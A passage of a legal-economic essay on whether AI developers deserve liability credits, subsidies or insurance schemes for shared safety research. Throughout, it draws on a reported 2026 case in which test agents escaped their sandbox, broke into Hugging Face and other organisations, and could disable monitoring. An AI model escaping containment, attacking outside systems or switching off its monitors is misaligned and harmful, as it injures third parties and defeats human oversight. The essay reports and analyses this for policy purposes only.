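OpenAI has a better example of a wider benefit. In late June, its agents found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. Other organisations use Artifactory, so a repair would protect them too. The discovery came from the same series of tests as the intrusion and from the same kind of misbehaviour, much as Barclays' profit in Guildford came from the same policy as its loss in London.

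A California court might even have to treat the discovery as OpenAI's own. Lotz mentions a 2025 state law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted by itself. If OpenAI is responsible when its agents break into a company, it can fairly claim responsibility when they find a flaw.

The claim weakens once a court asks what a careful company would have done. OpenAI could have run the same test in a better-sealed sandbox with its monitors switched on. The agents would probably still have found the flaw, the monitors would have caught them exploiting it, and OpenAI could have told JFrog sooner. Under Porat's principle, OpenAI gets no deduction, because the public would have lost nothing if the company had taken those precautions.

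The same reasoning applies to most of what either company learned from its tests. OpenAI ran a new experiment after the incident and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the test's infrastructure. Other developers might learn from this measurement, but it is also evidence that OpenAI already had an effective safeguard and had not used it. OpenAI can reply that these tests are meant to measure what a model can do without safeguards, but this does not explain why nobody was watching.

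### Credit for disclosure

The best evidence that either company made the other safer comes from OpenAI's admission that it had caused the Hugging Face attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its tests and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July, it had found all three of its incidents.

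Anthropic says it started the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it commends OpenAI for publishing. Anthropic's models had been able to reach the internet during some tests since at least April without anyone noticing, and the disclosure quickly led the company to close the gap. Hugging Face's earlier notice apparently had not been enough, probably because Hugging Face could not tell other developers that the attack had started in a safety test.

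The first, brief disclosure had this effect. OpenAI's technical report and the outside analysis, which are 37 and 91 pages long (Fortune, 2026), appeared five weeks later. They contain far more information, but there is no comparable evidence yet that another developer acted on them. The details might also help attackers, and OpenAI warns that criminals may copy the way its agents worked together.

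Anthropic's disclosure could have had a similar effect. In it, Anthropic urged other developers to review their own tests, and Lotz writes that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of bad behaviour by AI agents. Anthropic's announcement may have prompted some of the reviews, but OpenAI's announcement or companies' own worries would have prompted others.

The value of a disclosure depends on how much sooner it makes others act. Suppose, with invented figures, that badly sealed tests at one company create $120 million of expected catastrophic harm a year. If a competitor's disclosure prompts the company to fix them three months before it would have found the problem itself, the disclosure prevents $30 million of expected harm.

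OpenAI might also have had to come forward eventually, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police, who could have traced the attack. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's Office writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. If the state is right, OpenAI had less to volunteer. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a company should get no credit for a report it was already legally required to make.

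Even a very beneficial disclosure would not reduce N, because it came after the conduct that created the risk. Exxon's clean-up similarly led the Ninth Circuit to punish the company less but did not change the estimate of the harm. The disclosures are a stronger reason for leniency than Petri is, because they warned other developers about the same danger that the wrongdoing had revealed.

A court that gave leniency would have to watch for selective disclosure. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, since the total counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July, although the agents had been exchanging messages since May. The Vanguard USA's *California AG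 Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Bonta accusing the company of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

Anthropic also chose what to disclose. It searched only the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and promised to release one lightly redacted transcript while protecting the organisations involved. It was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. No state investigation comparable to California's has yet tested how complete Anthropic's account is.

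But California is already using OpenAI's published safety work against it in a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, as well as its later research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the published reports as evidence of transparency, but their use in the lawsuit gives AI companies' lawyers a reason to advise against publishing similar findings.

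American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator can still record the violation. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for AI could protect a developer that reported an agent's escape from its sandbox before the agent reached anyone else's computer. It would not excuse the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's three intrusions, but it might have led OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May.

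### The missing evidence

For the shared tools, a court would need to know who ran them on which models, what the developers changed as a result, whether the same fault came back when they tested again, and whether they would have found it with their own tools. Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure comes closest to providing this evidence, because the company has described what it did and why. But it has not published how often its models reached real systems before and after the changes, and even a rough estimate of the risk removed would require those figures.

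Evidence for the other side of the calculation is just as limited. METR argues that a proper investigation of an incident should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, what in their training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days, and the company set the period they were to examine. A court's experts would need at least as much access to competitors' systems to measure a spillover.

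## How a credit, a subsidy or joint liability would change developers' behaviour

Even if a court could measure how much a developer's shared research helped other companies, it would need a reason to grant a credit. The usual reason is that developers would share more. Suppose an $80 million safety project would save a developer $30 million in its own liability and lower the expected catastrophic harm from other companies' systems by $100 million. The project should go ahead because its total benefit is $130 million. Without a credit, the developer won't do it, because it would spend $80 million to save $30 million. If it expects a court to deduct the full $100 million from its liability, it comes out $50 million ahead and does the project.

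Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that real developers have this problem with exploratory safety research, because they pay for it up front while much of the benefit goes to competitors. They have better commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, such as made-up answers. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey gives this argument some support, but it doesn't show how much research a credit would add. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a similar problem in a mathematical model that covers everyday faults but not catastrophes. In that analysis, a company that supplies a language model to other businesses may spend too little on safety because those businesses keep part of the value.

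The credit also has to be roughly accurate. If the court accepts a claim that the project removed $400 million of risk elsewhere, the developer would be willing to spend up to $430 million on work worth $130 million. It would more likely spend the $80 million and keep the difference, but inflated credits would also make bad projects profitable. For example, another $80 million project might do nothing for the developer and remove only $25 million of risk elsewhere. If the court overestimated that benefit fourfold, a smaller error than has occurred in some carbon markets, it would grant a credit of $100 million, and the developer would make $20 million from a project that wasted $55 million.

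Underestimates do less damage in this example, because any credit above $50 million would get the original project done. A cautious court could deduct 60 cents for each dollar of estimated benefit and the developer would still do the project. The environmental regulators' limit of 80 cents per dollar spent would also work, since it would give a credit of $64 million. The developer would still pay a fifth of the cost, so it would have little reason to fund useless work, but it also wouldn't fund excellent work that helped only other companies.

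These sums apply only if the developer expects to pay for its attributed risk in full. If it expects to pay only a tenth, as it might under one reading of Weil's formula, the project saves it $3 million in its own liability and the $100 million credit is worth $10 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $80 million on the project.

### Fixed deductions and percentage discounts

The form of the credit affects how much the developer spends on making its own model safer. Suppose the developer's attributed risk, N, is $1 billion, and a $70 million safeguard would cut it by $100 million. The safeguard is worth having, but whether the developer installs it depends on how the court calculates the credit for shared research.

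| Credit for shared research | Charge without the safeguard | Charge with the safeguard | Saving | Does the developer install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $900 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Fixed deduction of $400 million | $600 million | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 40 per cent discount | $600 million | $540 million | $60 million | No |
| Fixed deduction of $1.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

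The fixed $400 million deduction and the 40 per cent discount both reduce the original charge to $600 million. But with the discount, the developer saves only 60 cents for every dollar by which it reduces its own risk, so it drops a safeguard that costs 70 cents per dollar of risk reduced. A judge who wanted to be lenient with a responsible company might well think in percentages, as the Ninth Circuit did when it lowered the ratio in Exxon's case.

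A percentage discount also gives the largest rewards to the developers that create the most risk. If two developers publish equally good research and each gets 40 per cent off, the one with $1 billion of attributed risk saves $400 million, while the one with $100 million saves $40 million.

A fixed deduction avoids both problems as long as it is well below the charge. The developer can have too little incentive to install the safeguard even when the credit is less than N. With a $400 million credit and an N of $450 million, the developer owes $50 million, so installing the safeguard can save it at most $50 million. It will install the safeguard only if N is above $470 million. A court could let the developer carry unused credit forward to a later case, which would give it some reason to keep reducing its risk, but it might never face one.

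In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that choose to take part, and that the law protect certified developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would reward a developer for meeting standards rather than for helping its competitors. For liability from misuse, however, it would work like a credit larger than N, because taking further precautions would not reduce a certified developer's tort liability. Its precautions against misuse would therefore depend on what the certifier required.

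A university or non-profit has no liability to reduce, so it cannot use a credit. A company that has made its own model very safe also gets very little from one. Legislators could let universities sell their credits to AI developers, but that would create something much like a carbon market, where both buyer and seller gain from an inflated estimate.

### Moral licensing

A credit might also make people less careful through moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned permission. List and Momeni tested for this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers. When they introduced corporate social responsibility (good works by a business), 24 per cent more workers harmed the firm by shirking their main duties.

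In another field experiment, however, an employer's good works substantially reduced false reports by its workers, by about as much as asking them to sign an honour code. Neither experiment closely resembles executives deciding whether to release a dangerous model, so the results are a reason to watch for moral licensing at AI companies but not to assume that it happens.

Even a small effect could matter. If pride in their published research made a developer's staff slightly careless, and N rose from $1 billion to $1.05 billion, the extra risk would cancel half of the shared project's $100 million benefit to others. In principle, the developer would pay for this through a higher N, but an evaluation of the model might not reveal the extra risk. A prize could have the same psychological effect as a credit, since both reward good work. A credit might be worse because it officially sets the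 good work against the harm, but the two experiments don't test that.

### Prizes and tax credits

Weil would leave the charge for risk unchanged and fund safety research separately, through prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy. He argues that liability can make developers pay for the danger they impose on third parties but is a poor way to produce public goods such as safety research.

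In the example of the $80 million project, a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million would be enough to get the developer to do the research, and the developer would still owe the full $1 billion for its dangerous model. A university could receive the same subsidy, and nobody would have to wait for a near miss. Officials could still overestimate the value of the research, but this would waste public money without reducing what anyone owed for creating risk.

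A legislature has to fund a subsidy with money that could go to schools or roads, whereas a court can grant a credit without a budget. A credit instead reduces the punitive damages that injured people receive or weakens deterrence, and these losses are less visible than public spending.

The most specific recent proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group. It would give companies a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their spending on safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a publicly available policy for managing risk as its models become more powerful. The group recommends that the credit expire after ten years. Axios (2025) reported in March that the group was about to urge Republicans to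 put the idea in their budget bill.

The conditions deal with some of the problems that a court would face. Requiring publication gives the public something for its money, and requiring a spending increase is a rough test of additionality. A company could get round the second condition by cutting its research spending one year so that the next year's budget counted as an increase. The qualifying research is also broad enough to include bias, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, which may be worth funding but often have little to do with catastrophe.

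The tax credit would be too small for the project in the example. A quarter of $80 million is $20 million, which together with the $30 million saving in liability leaves the developer $30 million short. With the same saving, the credit would be enough only if the project cost less than $40 million. The memo also does not say whether the government would pay the credit in cash. If it would not, the credit might be worth little to a company that owes no income tax because it is losing money, or to a university that pays none, and so would leave out some of the same researchers as a safety credit does.

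In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a larger version. They claim that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They would combine a tax credit for safety research with incentives for people to buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that American politicians reject anything that seems to handicap the country's companies in a race with China, whereas tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

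That is also a weakness, because a subsidy alone leaves the developer free to impose as much risk as before. Taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers would help, but they could lose no more than the benefits they had received, which might be far less than the harm they risked. According to TaxProf Blog, the proposal would tie the incentives to verifiable spending on work such as alignment research and testing models against attack. Spending is much easier to check than a reduction in risk, but it doesn't show whether the research worked.

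Rewards can also be non-financial. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends that governments favour AI systems with verified safety when buying AI, and that developers compete for prestige as well as tax credits. It uses Volvo, which built a reputation on safety, as a model. Volvo let other carmakers use its patent for the three-point seat belt without charge, even though no court had offered to reduce its liability in return.

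Competition could affect what a subsidy achieves. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the model, as more companies enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed rather than safety. In some cases, especially with few competitors, giving companies more resources makes the outcome safer. But that result depends on the state of the race, so a government would do better to pay for particular safety projects than to give developers unrestricted money. A safety credit has the same problem as unrestricted money, because the developer can spend what it saves on anything, including a faster release.

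### Making competitors pay

If competitors also have to pay for their attributed risk, adopting the technique in the example lowers their combined liability by $100 million. A rule of restitution could make them pay the developer for this benefit even though they never asked for it.

Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, illustrate the idea with a garden that costs its builder 15. It raises the value of her own house by 10 and of five neighbouring houses by 2 each. She won't build it for herself alone, and each neighbour hopes the others will contribute. The law could make the neighbours share the cost in proportion to their benefit, paying 7.5 between them, or hand over their whole benefit of 10. Either rule gives her a reason to build it.

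Under the first rule, competitors would pay about $62 million as their share of the safety project's $80 million cost. They would keep the other $38 million of their $100 million benefit, and the developer would end up about $12 million ahead. Under the second rule, competitors would pay the full $100 million and gain nothing, while the developer would end up $50 million ahead.

The second rule gives the developer more reason to look for further useful projects, because it earns a profit on each one, while the first gives competitors more reason to use the results. A company that has to hand over everything it saves has no reason to adapt a safety tool to its own model, just as a neighbour who keeps none of the garden's value has no reason to put in a window facing it. Since a shared tool removes no risk until somebody uses it, the first rule looks better for safety research. Cooter and Porat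 suggest a compromise for professionals who create such benefits regularly.

Restitution has two advantages over a credit. A university could claim it without being liable for anything. The industry's total liability also would not fall twice for the same reduction in risk, because the developer's competitors would pay the restitution.

But American law rarely allows such claims. Cooter and Porat's explanation is that the law has less need to intervene over benefits than over harms. They doubt that the reason is that benefits are harder to measure. An activity such as driving endangers many people, and if everyone at risk could veto it, some would hold out for large payments and much useful activity would stop. The law therefore lets people drive and makes them pay for the harm they wrongfully cause. With benefits, the usual problem is that some people refuse to contribute. This reduces the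 supply of gardens but does not end it, since three willing neighbours may pay for a garden that two others enjoy for free.

One established exception concerns money recovered through a lawsuit. If an heir sues and increases the value of an estate, the other heirs can have to share the cost even if they refused to support the case. Cooter and Porat would extend this approach to other benefits under five conditions:

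- the parties cannot realistically agree on payment beforehand
- there is little risk of overvaluing the benefit
- enforcing the rule costs no more than it gains
- neither the state nor the market would have provided the benefit anyway
- the activity has no harmful side effects that cancel the benefit

Most of these would be a problem for shared safety research. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so they could agree to split the cost. The benefit is easy to overvalue. Another laboratory might have published the same technique, and some techniques also make AI systems more powerful.

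Cooter and Porat also warn that someone entitled to the full value of a rescue might endanger people in order to rescue them. Similarly, a developer could publish an attack that works on its competitors' models and then bill them for the defence. A credit would create the same risk, because it would give the developer the same reward from a different source.

### A state insurer with risk-priced fees

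Trout would replace punitive damages for near misses with compulsory government insurance. Every developer would pay a fee before training a model above a certain size, and the fee would rise with the risk. A developer that made its training safer would therefore save money even if nothing went wrong, which is a clear advantage over punitive damages that apply only after a near miss.

The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, then survey experts each year about how likely each one was. Developers would take part because they know most about their own systems, but they would have a reason to understate the risk. To guard against this, Trout proposes that most respondents would be independent and that the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

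The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the other experts will say. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too. But honest experts can still be wrong about an event that has never happened. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

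The fees would help pay for shared research. Developers would put money into the projects they wanted, and the government would add more to projects with more contributors. The usual formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $5 million to the $80 million project, the government would pay the remaining $60 million. If one developer gave $20 million alone, the government would add nothing. This directs public money to research that several companies want, and nobody has to work out how much one of them helped the others. However, a developer could cheat by using several front companies to look like several contributors.

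Nuclear power provides a partial precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how American law divides the cost of a reactor accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government provides a third layer beyond that. The scheme has made a modest profit for the government. Trout points out that the government based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running an existing plant more safely. An AI fee based only on the computing power used in training would have the same fault.

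A more basic objection is that the public would carry the losses while companies kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this objection to state-backed compensation for AI harms and warns that such schemes could encourage carelessness. Risk-based fees address much of the problem, but only if the government sets them high enough and keeps them there when the industry complains. Insurance against human extinction is meaningless, so for that risk the fee would work purely as a tax.

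In the 2025 article, Trout, who by then worked for a company that insures AI, proposes making developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual owned by the main developers would bear its members' losses, so it would have a reason to pay for research that made all of them safer. It would spend $80 million to save $130 million even without a credit. Trout describes this as effectively a forced joint venture in safety research, but does not expect such an insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products.

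### Liability for competitors' catastrophes

Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay everything it owed, the other leading companies would cover the rest. Friedman expects this to make sharing safety tools worthwhile for every company, since each would pay less if its competitors became safer.

The example shows that this is only partly right. Suppose the project lowers the expected losses that competitors could not pay by $100 million, and the developer would have to cover a fifth of such losses. The developer would save $20 million through its competitors' greater safety and $30 million through its own, but the total of $50 million is less than the project's $80 million cost. If the developer had already built the technique for its own use, publishing it would cost little and save $20 million. Shared liability is therefore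 better at getting companies to release finished work than at getting one company to pay for new work.

Together, the companies would save $130 million, so they would all gain if they split the cost fairly. Friedman expects them to make such agreements and suggests an exemption from competition law to make clear that the agreements are legal. This is plausible because there are few leading developers, although each would still prefer the others to pay.

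Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's risk, judged by figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they are a poor measure of how careful a company is. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards would have the same share as a reckless one of the same size.

A company might also take more risks if it knew that others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman would guard against this mainly by making the company spend everything it has before anyone else contributes. He would consider exceptions, for instance if a company about to make an important safety breakthrough would otherwise go bankrupt. Such an exception is a kind of safety credit, because it would spare a company some of the consequences of a disaster on account of its research. It would also give any AI company facing bankruptcy an incentive to claim that it was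 close to a breakthrough.

Shared liability cannot replace a charge for the largest risks, because the whole industry could not pay for the worst catastrophes. But it would reduce the range of harms that nobody can pay for, and Friedman says it could operate alongside other rules.

### The danger of secrecy

The best argument for a safety credit is that charging developers for attributed risk could make them more secretive. Suppose a developer invents a technique that saves any company using it $50 million in liability. If the developer keeps the technique secret, each competitor pays $50 million more than it does. Without the charge, it would have no such advantage.

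Suppose the developer has two competitors and publishing the technique would cost it $40 million in lost business. Without a credit, it keeps the technique secret, and the competitors' systems carry $100 million of expected harm that the technique could have removed. An accurate credit would lead it to publish. A prize could do the same, but the government, unlike the developer, may not know that the technique exists. It would have to find out, or have offered a prize for something like it in advance.

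The developer could also sell the technique to its competitors, who would be willing to pay up to $100 million for it. But they might not believe that it worked until they had seen it, and then they might copy it without paying. A credit would be most useful where such sales fail.

Developers would share some safety research without a credit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which followed an international conference, identifies areas of mutual interest where developers would share their work out of self-interest. Anthropic released Petri without being promised a credit. There are no good figures on how much other safety work companies withhold, so it is hard to know how much more they would publish if courts reduced their liability in return.

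A credit is also a clumsy way to address developers' fear that opponents will use their published findings in court, as California is doing with OpenAI's. It might offset part of the resulting loss, but a law limiting the use of such reports in court would address the problem directly.

### Releasing a model to use the credit

The strongest objection to a credit is that, even if the court measures the benefit perfectly, it can make it profitable to release a model whose expected harm exceeds its earnings. Suppose a developer has already published research that reduced the harm other companies were expected to cause by $400 million. It now has a model that would earn it $700 million but add $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm. Without a credit, it would owe the full $1 billion and lose $300 million, so it wouldn't release the model. With the credit, it would owe only $600 million and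 make $100 million, so it would.

The research protects other companies whether or not the developer releases anything. The release therefore adds the full $1 billion of expected harm in return for $700 million, ignoring any further benefit to customers. The developer goes ahead only because of the credit. A $400 million prize would not cause the release, because the developer would keep the prize whether or not it released anything. A fixed deduction preserves the incentive to install safeguards but does not prevent such a release, because the developer has to do something dangerous before it has any liability to deduct the credit from.

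The objection doesn't apply if the benefit depended on the release, for example because outside researchers could have discovered the technique only by studying the released model. A charge of $600 million would then give the developer the right incentive.

A credit may also reward developers for researching safety methods when the problem is that they don't use the ones they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. OpenAI, for example, left existing monitors out of its cybersecurity tests. Charging a company in full for the risk from its system gives it a reason to use the safeguards it already has, but a credit for earlier research reduces that charge.

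Legislators could fix most of these faults by setting the amount before the research began, making universities eligible, and paying the credit in cash whether or not the recipient ever released a dangerous model. But the credit would then no longer be a deduction from anybody's liability, and would become the kind of subsidy that Weil recommends.
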